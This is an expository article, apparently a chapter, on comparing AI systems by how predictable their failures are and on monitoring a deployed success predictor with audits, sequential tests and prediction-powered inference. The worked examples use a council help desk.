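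A's Brier score in use is 0.495 − 0.45q, where q is its success rate on type 3, so A keeps its lead over B if q is above about 76%. If q is 60% and the other two types share the remaining inputs equally, A keeps its lead as long as type 3 makes up less than about 28% of the inputs. In general, A keeps its lead if its Brier score rises by less than 0.09 (the original lead) more than B's does. In the example, A's score rose by 0.1375 and B's fell by 0.025, a difference of 0.1625.

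A surprise that affects both systems equally doesn't necessarily change their order. If both systems' success rates on type 3 had been 25 points lower than predicted, A would still have been ahead, by 0.18 to 0.24.

The answer also depends on the measure. A's AUROC falls from 0.90 on the benchmark to 0.72 in use, and B's from 0.63 to 0.62, so A is still the more predictable system when measured by discrimination. B's good Brier score in use comes mostly from its accuracy. A predictor that gave every input a 0.80 chance of success would score 0.16, almost the same as B's actual predictor.

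### What PredictaBoard found

PredictaBoard, which introduced the predictably valid region, is the public comparison closest to the buyer's problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the results of 41 language models and fitted 12 success predictors to each, for 492 pairs of model and predictor. Each predictor combined one of four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with one of three standard classifiers (two kinds of logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees). None used the model's activations or answer.

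The researchers fitted the predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 11,383 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and tested them on other MMLU-Pro questions. They then applied the same predictors to the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Discrimination was weak even on MMLU-Pro. Most pairs had an AUROC close to chance, and a few had one near 0.7. Results were similar on Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that models of different accuracy can be compared. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a predictor that always gives the model's average accuracy scores 0. The best pairs scored about 0.15.

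In PredictaBoard, the predictably valid regions were fairly large at a tolerance of 20% errors (a threshold of 0.8). The most accurate model already answered 75% of MMLU-Pro correctly, so its predictor had to raise accuracy by only five points to meet that tolerance. At tolerances of 10% and 5% the regions shrank drastically, and at stricter ones they were close to zero for every pair. The order of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, even on the same benchmark, so a buyer has to choose a tolerance before judging which pair is the most predictable.

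On BIG-Bench Hard, the valid regions were smaller and different pairs led. Winkler's score and AUROC also got worse, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the loss in calibration as especially large. They suggest that the leading pairs on MMLU-Pro may not generalise best.

Part of this change is an artefact of missing data, because PredictaBoard has no BIG-Bench Hard results for three of the 41 models, all versions of GPT-4o. One of them, GPT-4o-2024-08-06, was the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro and belonged to the best pair at the 20% tolerance, but without results it couldn't lead on BIG-Bench Hard. The three versions account for 36 of the 492 pairs, so the BIG-Bench Hard ranking contains only 456. Their absence may also be part of the reason the leaders' valid regions shrank, since accurate models tend to have the largest regions.

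The researchers published the result for every question, so anyone can correct this by removing the three models from both rankings and comparing all 456 remaining pairs instead of only the few at the top. Until someone does, the change of leaders is weak evidence that predictability rankings don't persist.

The regions on BIG-Bench Hard also make the predictors look better than they would in deployment, because PredictaBoard sets each region's threshold using the marked answers to the same questions. An operator with unmarked questions would have to reuse the threshold from MMLU-Pro. The published regions therefore show how well a predictor ranks the new questions, assuming its threshold has already been corrected for them.

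In PredictaBoard's MMLU-Pro results, every predictor with a high AUROC belonged to an accurate model, so accuracy and predictability went together across the whole collection. But among the model-predictor pairs that scored well on both, the correlation was negative. A buyer who considers only strong systems may therefore have to give up accuracy for predictability more often than the overall trend suggests.

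### Picking the best of hundreds

The leaders on a benchmark would lose some of their lead in deployment even if nothing else changed. Every measured score depends partly on luck in the choice of test questions, and the pairs at the top of a long list tend to be ones that had good luck. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

Suppose 492 systems all have a true AUROC of 0.70. A buyer tests each one on a separate sample of 400 questions, and each system answers half of its questions correctly. The standard error of each measured AUROC is about 0.026. The highest of the 492 measurements is on average about three standard errors above the true value, so the winning system appears to have an AUROC of about 0.78. On new questions from the same benchmark, it would score about 0.70. A researcher who retested it only on a different benchmark would attribute the whole drop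 to the change of benchmark, even though selecting the highest score caused part of it.

Real differences between systems reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the true differences are as large as the measurement errors, about half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average is luck. Two measurements of the same systems, on separate samples from one benchmark, then have a correlation of only 0.5. So a rank correlation of 0.5 between two benchmarks could occur even if the true order were the same on both, because the tests were small.

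The bias in PredictaBoard is probably smaller than in this example, because all its pairs share the same test questions and each model appears in 12 pairs, so chance affects their scores in partly the same way. But Pacchiardi and colleagues choose the top pairs by their results on the test questions and report those same results. They also choose the top pairs on BIG-Bench Hard by their results on that benchmark, whereas a buyer needs to know how the pair that won on MMLU-Pro ranks there.

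Chance affects the ranking more when the tolerance is strict. At a 5% tolerance, a few unexpected errors among the highest predictions can shrink a valid region to almost nothing, so the ranking depends on a handful of questions.

### The order of 15 models on unseen benchmarks

The AUROCs that Zhou and colleagues report for 15 language models on unseen questions, tasks and benchmarks allow a better test of whether models keep their order. They cover every model and involve no selection of winners. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' order on unseen questions and their order on harder material. These correlations are calculated from the published AUROCs; the study compares predictors and doesn't report them.

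| Predictor | Order on unseen tasks | Order on unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.95 | −0.79 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.85 | 0.81 |

When the new tasks came from benchmarks the predictor had already seen, all three predictors largely preserved the models' order of predictability. On unseen benchmarks, the result depended heavily on the predictor, although the models and questions were the same. The fine-tuned LLaMA preserved most of the order, but the embeddings nearly reversed it. GPT-4o, for instance, went from most predictable to second least predictable. The predictor that used embeddings had probably learned to tell benchmarks apart. That helps most with a model whose accuracy varies widely between benchmarks, but it also misleads most about such a model when the benchmark is new.

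So a buyer has to judge a system's predictability together with a particular predictor, because changing the predictor can change which system stays more predictable.

The correlation for the demand ratings was middling mainly because predictability fell further for the reasoning models, as a group, than for the ordinary ones. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 swapped places in predictability between unseen questions and unseen benchmarks, and 25 of those pairs combined a reasoning model with an ordinary one. The rank correlation was 0.93 within the nine ordinary models and 0.66 within the six reasoning models, where every swap involved the smallest one. On unseen questions, o1 was easier to predict than LLaMA-3.2-11B (an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.820), but on unseen benchmarks it was much harder (0.710 against 0.786).

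GPT-4o was easier to predict than the more accurate o1 on unseen questions, and its lead in AUROC grew from 0.03 to 0.12 on unseen benchmarks. This is about as favourable a case as there could be for preferring the more predictable system. Under the two-bell-curve assumption used earlier for o1, if an operator accepts only the half of the questions with the highest scores, about 9% of GPT-4o's accepted answers on unseen benchmarks would be wrong, compared with 8% of o1's. If the operator accepts only the top 30%, GPT-4o does slightly better, with 5.4% wrong compared with 5.9%. So even a large, lasting lead in predictability barely made up for accuracy that was 13 points lower, and only for an operator willing to refuse most questions.

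### Accuracy rankings and calibration rankings

Before language models, researchers asked the same question about accuracy and got an encouraging answer. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of image classifiers on data like their training data with their accuracy on shifted data. It covered more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model as a point after rescaling both accuracies so that they had no upper or lower limit.

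In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. For 219 models tested on a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation (an R² of 0.996). For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984 when each model was scored on the region where it did worst. The models were generally less accurate on the new data, but they ranked in nearly the same order as on the old data.

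Some tasks were exceptions. Among classifiers that found tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On wildlife photos from new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed one line (R² of 0.881), and models trained from scratch followed another much less closely (0.536). This split by type of model resembles the pattern in the demand ratings, where the order held among the ordinary models but not between them and the reasoning models.

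R² can also be high even when closely matched models swap ranks, because it is calculated across models ranging from poor to excellent. Buyers usually compare closely matched models.

Calibration has a less encouraging record. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods of estimating a network's uncertainty on increasingly shifted data. They distorted images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. One method, temperature scaling, adjusts all of a network's probabilities with a single number fitted on ordinary validation data. It gave good calibration on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its calibration worsened as the distortion increased. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did better at strong distortion. On data about online advert clicks, temperature scaling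 gave a worse Brier score than no correction once the researchers scrambled some of the inputs.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, a method called stochastic variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the original test set but the best Brier scores when the digits were strongly rotated or moved.

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better accuracy and calibration on the original test data usually don't lead to better calibration on shifted data. They also report that the methods ranked in mostly the same order across their experiments, except on MNIST. The two findings are compatible because ensembles tended to lead whenever the data had shifted. A method's results on one kind of shifted data were therefore a better guide to its results on another kind than its original test results were. This gives buyers a reason to compare systems on several benchmarks that their predictors have never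 seen, and to give little weight to results on the source benchmark.

Neither study directly answers the buyer's question. Miller and colleagues compared systems by accuracy, not predictability. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating confidence, usually for networks of similar design.

### Tests with language models in 2026

Accuracy rankings of language models don't always carry over to other tests as well as those of image classifiers do. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked language models on conversations in European languages and compared the order of five of them with their order on other tests. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.60 with LMArena, where users vote on answers, 0.40 with a test of graduate-level science questions, and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of web research. Five models form ten pairs, so 0.60 means that eight pairs were in the same order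 and 0.00 means that five were. Five models are far too few for firm conclusions, but the order changed most on BrowseComp, where the work is quite different from conversation.

Some confidence methods keep their calibration advantage on new kinds of data, and others lose it. *CALIBER* (2026) uses mathematics problems to train a model to state its confidence before and after it reasons, and its advantage carried over to science questions and trivia. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a variant based on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but less well calibrated than its sister variant under every family of shifts. When the researchers moved it from one kind of mathematics to another, it did worse than the model's raw token probabilities, so a buyer who had picked it for its results on familiar data could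 have done better with no method at all. The researchers suspect that the relationship between those probabilities and the agreement among a model's answers differs between datasets.

Changing the settings can also affect models equally or unequally. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested conformal shortlists for eight models, meant to include the right answer 90% of the time. The deployed models ran with compressed weights and a fixed amount of randomness, and the researchers calibrated the shortlists under either the same settings or different ones. On MMLU-Pro, the shortlists included the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when the settings matched, but only 63.9% when they didn't, and all eight models then missed the target. On DBpedia-14, a set of encyclopedia entries to classify, only some of the models missed it.

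The DBpedia-14 result is more worrying for a buyer choosing between systems, because if only some models fail, a comparison made under the old settings may have favoured one that fails. If every model fails, the buyer has to recalibrate whichever one they choose.

Badshah and colleagues also applied acceptance thresholds for AI judges calibrated on one benchmark to other benchmarks. With a target error rate of 10%, thresholds transferred successfully between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are similarly difficult, but thresholds from the easier RewardBench allowed error rates of up to 20% on harder benchmarks. So two judges calibrated on the same easy benchmark could both miss the target, but a judge for which the new benchmark is especially hard will miss it by more.

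Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude models were comparatively well calibrated on both of their agent benchmarks. Discrimination in recent models has generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA's research tasks, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. The ranking of older and newer models by discrimination can therefore depend on the benchmark. These results rest on the agents' own confidence ratings, so using an outside predictor might change the ranking.

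No published study seems to have tested, with frozen predictors, whether systems chosen for their predictability on one benchmark remain more predictable than the alternatives on real requests.

### Simple boundaries and fitted boundaries

The best argument that the system chosen for predictability stays more predictable is that the cause of its failures can be the same in deployment. Birch, the invented help-desk system that failed only on tax questions, might fail on them because it has no access to the tax rules. That would affect residents' questions as much as benchmark questions. The rule that Birch fails only on tax questions is also simple, so the council can test it with a few dozen new questions before relying on it. Such a system should stay predictable wherever the predictor can still recognise a tax question.

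Some of the evidence fits this view. The ordinary models stayed in nearly the same order under the demand ratings, which mean the same thing on any benchmark, but their order reversed under the embeddings. Some differences in predictability may also come from the system's own randomness, which changing the benchmark doesn't remove. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent across runs as larger ones, so a less accurate system could have a lasting advantage in consistency.

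However, a predictor's success on a benchmark doesn't show that it has found what causes the language model to fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the worst mistakes of the predictor in their best pair. The questions that GPT-4o answered correctly despite low predictions were very long, and many were about law or engineering. The questions it got wrong despite high predictions were short and often looked straightforward. The researchers attribute these surprises to the language model and consider the predictor's estimates reasonable. But the predictor may also have learned that long legal and engineering questions are hard, a rule that works on average in MMLU-Pro but is of little use for the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard. Choosing among predictors on the source benchmark favours such rules, as the study with 100 reference questions had already suggested.

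Choosing a system then adds a second round of fitting, because a buyer who compares hundreds of pairs will tend to choose a system whose failures happen to correlate with the benchmark's subjects or formats.

Suppliers could improve a system's Brier score by making the system worse. If the supplier of System A from the reversal made it fail every type 2 question, its accuracy would fall from 55% to 47.5%, but its Brier score would improve from 0.0875 to about 0.024, because its results on type 2 questions would be fully predictable. A leaderboard that rewarded low Brier scores would rank the worse product higher. The predictably valid region is harder to manipulate in this way. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that developers can optimise reliability scores in general without fixing the underlying failures.

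The two arguments differ on how often the cause of a boundary found on a benchmark also operates in deployment. Existing results suggest that it does so often enough for the more predictable system to remain the more predictable one when the new tasks resemble the benchmark tasks and the systems are of the same kind. The results give much less support for using a single benchmark to choose between systems of different kinds, such as a reasoning model and an ordinary one.

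### A study that could decide

A decisive study would compare pairs of systems in which one is more predictable on the source benchmark and the other is at least as accurate. Twenty pairs would be enough for a useful answer if no system appeared in more than one pair and some pairs combined different kinds of system. If the two systems in each pair were equally likely to be the more predictable one on new material, the system chosen for predictability would stay ahead in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2% of the time.

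The researchers would divide the source benchmark into three random parts. They would fit the predictors on the first part, choose the more predictable system in each pair on the second, and measure its lead on the third. Using a separate part to measure the lead keeps the luck that helped a system get chosen from inflating its lead before any shift occurs. The researchers would also use the agreement between the second and third parts, which shows how stable the order is when nothing has changed, as the baseline for results on new material.

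The researchers would then freeze the predictors and the acceptance thresholds and apply them to several unseen benchmarks and to a random sample of real requests. Both systems in a pair would have to answer every request, including those a predictor would have refused, so that the study had outcomes for all of them. With differences between systems like those in the worked reversal, marking each system's answers to 1,000 requests would be enough to measure a lead in Brier score to within about 0.02 either way. For 40 systems that is 40,000 answers, so the researchers would probably need a language model to mark most of them and people to check a random sample.

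For each pair, the study would report the chosen system's lead in Brier score, AUROC and selective error at the frozen threshold, because the ranking can reverse on one measure but not another. It should also report accuracy in deployment, because a system that keeps its lead in AUROC may still give more wrong answers than the rejected one.

To separate causes from fitted patterns, the researchers would use two predictors for every system. One would be a rule of no more than three conditions, written in plain words before anyone looks at the new data, such as "fails on tax questions and on questions with attachments". The other would be the most accurate predictor they can fit on the source benchmark. If leads in predictability survive on the new data when measured with the plain rules but not with the fitted predictors, buyers should choose systems whose failures someone can describe. If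 they survive with both, a benchmark ranking is good enough. If they survive with neither, a buyer who gives up accuracy for predictability on a benchmark will lose the predictability advantage in use.

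## Monitoring a success predictor after deployment

An operator doesn't have to wait for such a study to find out how well its own success predictor works. It can check a random sample of its own users' requests, and it has to keep checking, because questions, systems and rules change. For the council's help desk, monitoring would take six steps:

1. Log every question with its predicted probability, the decision to accept or refuse it, the answer, and the versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the predictor.
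2. Draw a random sample of the logged questions.
3. Find out whether the system's answer to each sampled question was right.
4. Estimate calibration, discrimination and selective error, both overall and for groups such as tax questions or long questions.
5. Test whether any of these measures is worse than on the source data by more than the council tolerates.
6. If so, recalibrate the predictor or send the affected questions to staff.

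The log must keep the prediction that the council used at the time. If staff recompute last month's predictions with this month's predictor, they will be auditing a predictor that wasn't in use when residents received those answers. The people who mark the answers shouldn't see the predictions, because a predicted success probability of 0.95 makes an answer look right.

The sample has to be random because complaints reveal only the errors that residents notice. Residents will phone the council if their paper isn't collected, but they may never find out that they overpaid for a permit.

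The council can still audit some topics more heavily than others if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the system accepts 1,000 parking questions and 200 tax questions, and the council marks 100 of each. It finds 3 errors on parking and 15 on tax, so 9% of the marked answers are wrong. But each marked parking question represents ten accepted questions and each marked tax question represents two, so the estimated selective error is (3 × 10 + 15 × 2)/1,200, or 5%. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops this idea into a method for choosing which cases to label while keeping the confidence intervals valid.

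### Running refused questions out of sight

The system never runs on a refused question, so the log contains no answer to check. An audit of accepted questions can therefore tell the council whether it accepts too many, but not whether it refuses too many. Like the router that never tried its cheap model on long questions, the council wouldn't find out if a new model version had learned to handle tax reductions.

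Missing outcomes also distort the measure of discrimination. In the earlier table of ten council questions, the predictor's AUROC was 0.875. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the council sees outcomes for only the top seven questions, and the AUROC among those is 0.5, the same as chance. The AUROC drops because the predictor was most useful in ranking three of the four failures last, and the council no longer sees those outcomes.

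To repair this, the council can run the system on a random share of the refused questions without showing anyone the answer. A member of staff still answers the resident, so nobody receives an answer that was predicted to be wrong. The marker can then compare the hidden answer with the staff member's reply. If the council runs 5% of refused questions this way, it counts each one as 20 when calculating AUROC or calibration over all questions.

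The council may want to run a larger share of the questions just below the threshold, since it would accept these if it lowered the threshold slightly. It should still run a few from the bottom of the scale, where it would otherwise miss a large improvement in the system.

A hidden run shows whether the answer was correct, but not what the resident would have done with it. If the council defines success as the resident not having to phone afterwards, the marker has to guess whether they would have needed to.

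### How many marked answers a check needs

Suppose the selective error was 5% on the source data and the council wants to know if it has risen to 8%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The usual approximation for the number of marked answers is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

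| Rise in selective error | Marked accepted answers needed |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 |
| 5% to 8% | 383 |
| 5% to 6% | 3,118 |
| 1% to 2% | 793 |

With 383 answers, the council expects about 19 errors at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at about 27. Monitoring a more accurate system to the same relative precision takes more answers, because the system makes fewer errors. For example, detecting a doubling of the error rate takes more answers when the rate starts at 1% than when it starts at 5%.

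If the system accepts 140 questions a day and the council marks one in ten of the answers, it takes about four weeks to collect 383 marked answers. At an error rate of 8%, residents would receive about 300 wrong answers in that time.

These figures are correct only if the council knows the old error rate exactly. If the 5% is an estimate from a benchmark sample the same size as the new one, each sample needs 834 marked answers.

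Checking each topic separately requires many more marked answers. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% in each of eight topics would take 3,064 in total. With 50 per topic, the council can reliably detect only a rise from 5% to about 15% or more. Discrimination is also hard to measure when failures are rare. A sample with 19 failures leaves AUROC uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, so the council could easily miss a moderate decline in discrimination.

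### Why repeated checks need a different test

The calculation above is for a single check. If the council applies the same 5% test to a new sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any change is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Repeatedly testing a growing sample causes a similar problem, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They set an ordinary test to give false alarms 10% of the time, and it did so when they ran it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they repeated it as new data arrived, the false-alarm rate quickly passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks prevented this but made the test much less sensitive.

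Their own method is a sequential test, which allows the operator to look after every new outcome. It works as follows:

1. From marked source data, calculate an upper bound U on the system's true error rate there.
2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound L on the error rate in use. This bound is wide enough to hold at every point in time at once, with a chosen probability.
3. Raise the alarm when L is greater than U + ε, where ε is the increase that the operator tolerates.

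If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. Outcomes can arrive late or in batches. The method works for any bounded loss, so the council can use it to monitor the predictor's Brier score, or selective error if it enters only accepted questions. The method doesn't apply directly to AUROC, which compares pairs of cases instead of averaging over single ones.

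The protection makes the test less sensitive to small increases in the error rate. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate with 1,000 source examples. With a tolerance of 5 points, L had to rise more than 7.5 points above the measured rate to trigger the alarm.

A long period of good results can also delay the alarm, because when the error rate may drift, the test tracks the average since monitoring began. Suppose the council tolerates an average error rate of 10%, and the rate is 5% for the first 1,000 audited questions and then jumps to 15%. The true average doesn't pass 10% until after another 1,000 audited questions, and the test needs still more to detect the change.

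Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every time step and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. This catches recent changes sooner, but false alarms will eventually occur. The average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps. With δ = 0.05, that could be as few as 20 steps. An operator who wants a guaranteed average of at least 1,000 steps needs δ = 0.001. A simpler option is to restart the test whenever the supplier installs a new version, since the old results then describe a different system.

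### Where the outcomes come from

All these calculations assume that someone can tell whether an answer was right. The council has four main sources for this:

| Source of outcomes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Can judge whether an answer is correct and complete | Slow and expensive |
| Delayed results, such as a rejected application | Show what happened to the resident | Arrive late, and other causes can affect them |
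| User feedback | Plentiful and cheap | Comes from a minority, who may not know the right answer |
| AI graders | Can mark every answer at once | May make the same mistakes as the system |

Experts are the best source for most questions, but they disagree. The council should have two people mark some of the same answers to measure how often this happens. If the markers disagreed on 4% of answers, that would hide a rise in errors from 1% to 2%.

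Delayed results can make a system look better than it is if successes are reported sooner than failures. A resident may receive a permit within a week but find out a month later that it covers the wrong street. If the council counts the results it has after two weeks, it will include the successes but miss many of the failures. It should wait the same length of time for every case before counting it.

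Users tend to leave most errors unreported and to flag some correct answers as wrong. Suppose residents flag 20% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, they flag 10 wrong answers and about 10 right ones, and 40 errors go unreported. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT router partly on signals from users. Such signals may be good enough for choosing between models, but they don't give an error rate.

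AI graders can check far more answers than staff can, but even small biases matter when errors are rare. If the true error rate is 5%, a grader that catches every error but also rejects 5% of correct answers will produce an estimate of 9.75%. A grader that learned from the same outdated web pages as the help desk may also mark the help desk's wrong answers as correct, such as that the council still collects paper on Tuesday.

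### Correcting cheap grades with trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference combines many AI grades with a few trusted ones. Suppose an AI grader judges 6.0% of 2,000 accepted answers wrong. The AI grader and council staff both grade another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same period. Among these, the AI grader finds 8 errors (4.0%) and staff find 11 (5.5%), so the AI grader's rate is 1.5 points too low. Adding 1.5 points to the large sample's 6.0% gives an estimated error rate of 7.5%.

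The estimate is right on average however bad the AI grader is, because the calculation uses the staff grades to measure and remove the grader's bias. A good grader makes the estimate more precise. If the AI and staff disagree on only five of the 200 answers, the standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the staff grades alone. Staff would have to mark about 340 answers to reach the same precision without AI grades.

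A bad grader adds noise, so *PPI++* (2023), a later and more efficient version, lets the operator reduce its influence with a weight η:

estimate = trusted average + η × (AI average on the large sample − AI average on the small sample)

Setting η = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting η = 0 leaves out the AI grader's grades. The best weight is larger when the two kinds of grade agree more closely. For these numbers it would be about 0.78, which gives an estimate of 7.1%. The operator should choose the weight using earlier data, because choosing it with the same grades used in the estimate can bias the result.

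In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built this estimate into a sequential test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's. They monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered benchmark questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with its true answer and 15 that another model had graded. From step 200, they added harder questions that a larger model had failed.

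The model's average error passed the allowed limit at step 280. The test with AI grades raised the alarm at about step 500, and the test without them at about step 530. After the error passed the limit, the test without AI grades needed 250 trusted labels, and adding the grades saved about 30 of them. This is a small saving for 15 AI grades per step. A likely reason is that the combined estimate for a single step can range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, so the test needs a wider safety margin.

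Better graders led to earlier alarms. With the weight adjusted as data came in, the alarm came at step 509 on average when the grader was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and at step 450 when it was GPT-4.1. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit in the researchers' tests, but their standard setting allows a 25% chance of a false alarm. That is more than many operators would accept, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm.

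### Estimating accuracy without any labels

Some methods do not use trusted grades. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a way to detect a harmful rise in error from unlabelled production data alone. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on an assumption about the deployed model's calibration that operators can hardly verify. The objection is especially serious for a success predictor, because its calibration is what the operator wants to check. When Zhang and colleagues tested a different label-free method on increasingly noisy images, it never raised the alarm, although the true error had passed the limit.

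*On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark, AEBench, to test how accurately 12 methods estimate a language model's average score from unlabelled questions. Some methods average the model's confidence or, like Garg and colleagues' method, count the answers above a confidence threshold. Others use labelled source data to learn how the model's uncertainty relates to its score. The main experiments used Llama3-8B and ten datasets.

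When the new questions came from the same dataset as the labelled ones, the best single-feature methods were off by an average of 3.4 points. Assuming the score hadn't changed gave an average error of 3.5 points. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 29 points, because the model was badly overconfident.

The researchers then fitted the methods on one dataset and used them on another. The next table compares some of the methods' errors with the actual difference in score between the two datasets, which is roughly the error an operator would make by assuming that nothing had changed.

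| Labelled dataset → new dataset | Actual difference, in points | Error of the best label-free method, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) → MMLU (exam questions) | 24.4 | 3.7 |
| CosmosQA → HaluEval (text summaries) | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews) → Amazon (product reviews) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| TriviaQA with web pages → TriviaQA with Wikipedia | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) → TriviaQA with Wikipedia | 28.8 | 26.2 |

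The method succeeded from CosmosQA to MMLU, where it detected most of a large drop in the score without any labels. But even the best method missed almost the whole drop from CosmosQA to text summaries and from SQuAD to TriviaQA. The small errors on film and product reviews are weak evidence that the methods work, because the score barely changed there.

Hu and colleagues report only the best method for each of the 48 pairs of datasets, and identifying that method requires labels. Even the best method was typically off by 4 to 5 points, and by more than 10 in nine pairs. A council can't use such an estimate to notice a rise in errors from 5% to 8%, because the estimate is typically off by more than those 3 points. The estimates also cover only the average score, so they don't show whether the predictor still ranks questions correctly.

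Input-drift alarms are a less demanding kind of label-free monitoring. They compare the wording, topics or embeddings of new inputs with those of the source data and flag any large difference, but they don't measure the predictor's error. An alarm goes off when residents send more tax questions in spring, even if every prediction is still accurate. It also misses changes such as the council moving paper collection to Friday, which can make predictions wrong without changing the questions residents ask.

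Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the visible size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. They distorted handwritten digits in several ways and tested a network trained on clean ones. Shifting the digit sideways or up and down was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the network's accuracy. In another test they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest of three levels consistently did harm. An operator can still use a drift alarm to decide when to mark more answers, as long as the operator doesn't mark fewer because the alarm is silent.

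### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Instead of waiting for an alarm, an operator can adjust its settings after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for conformal prediction. In the earlier complaints example, the council wanted its shortlist to miss the right department at most 10% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the tolerated miss rate α fixed. The adaptive version uses a working rate αₜ for complaint number t and changes it afterwards:

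αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the shortlist missed the right department and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next shortlist longer or leaves it unchanged. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate stays level only when the shortlists miss 10% of the time.

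Gibbs and Candès prove that after T complaints, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of complaints, no matter what changes or how often. Once the working rate is below 0, the shortlist contains every department and can't miss, so the rate can't fall further. Once the rate is above 1, the shortlist contains no departments and can't hit, so the rate can't rise further. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which means the effects of misses and hits on it must nearly cancel over time.

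The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With the settings above and a starting rate of 0.1, the bound after T complaints is 181/T. The miss rate could still be 18 percentage points from its target after 1,000 complaints, and 1.8 points from it after 10,000. These are worst cases, but the council can't rule them out in advance. Raising γ to 0.05 would reduce the bound at 1,000 complaints to 1.9 points, but then three misses in a row would put every department on the next shortlist.

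The method also guarantees nothing about any single complaint. Listing every department for nine complaints out of ten and none for the tenth would meet the target but be useless. The misses could also all be on long complaints, or on complaints from residents who write in a second language.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock prices, using it to predict a range for the next day's volatility. They show four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary method's ranges failed to cover the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to its 90% target over two-year periods. But stock traders learn the true value every day, whereas a council may wait weeks for an outcome or never get one.

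The council could apply the same idea to its acceptance threshold λ:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(errₜ − α)

with errₜ equal to 1 if the system accepted question t and answered it wrongly. By the same reasoning, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer can't stay above α in the long run. As with conformal risk control, this isn't a limit on selective error. If the council aims at selective error instead and adjusts the threshold only after accepted questions, one bad run could push the threshold above every prediction. The system would then accept nothing, no outcomes would arrive, and the threshold would never come down. Hidden runs of refused questions would prevent this.

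### When to validate the predictor again

Operators know about many changes before any test could detect them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an AI system applies only to the exact configuration that the operator tested. Whenever someone changes a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, they recommend recording the change and testing the affected parts again. For the council, the main triggers would be these:

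| Trigger | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new model, new instructions or a new tool | Predictions for a random sample of recent questions, run through the new version |
| A new council rule or an updated document | Predictions and answers on the affected topics |
| A stricter definition of success | Calibration and the threshold, after marking old answers again |
| A new group of users or a new language | A separate audit sample from that group |
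| An alarm from the sequential test, or a sudden change in coverage | A larger audit sample, with staff handling the affected questions until the results are in |

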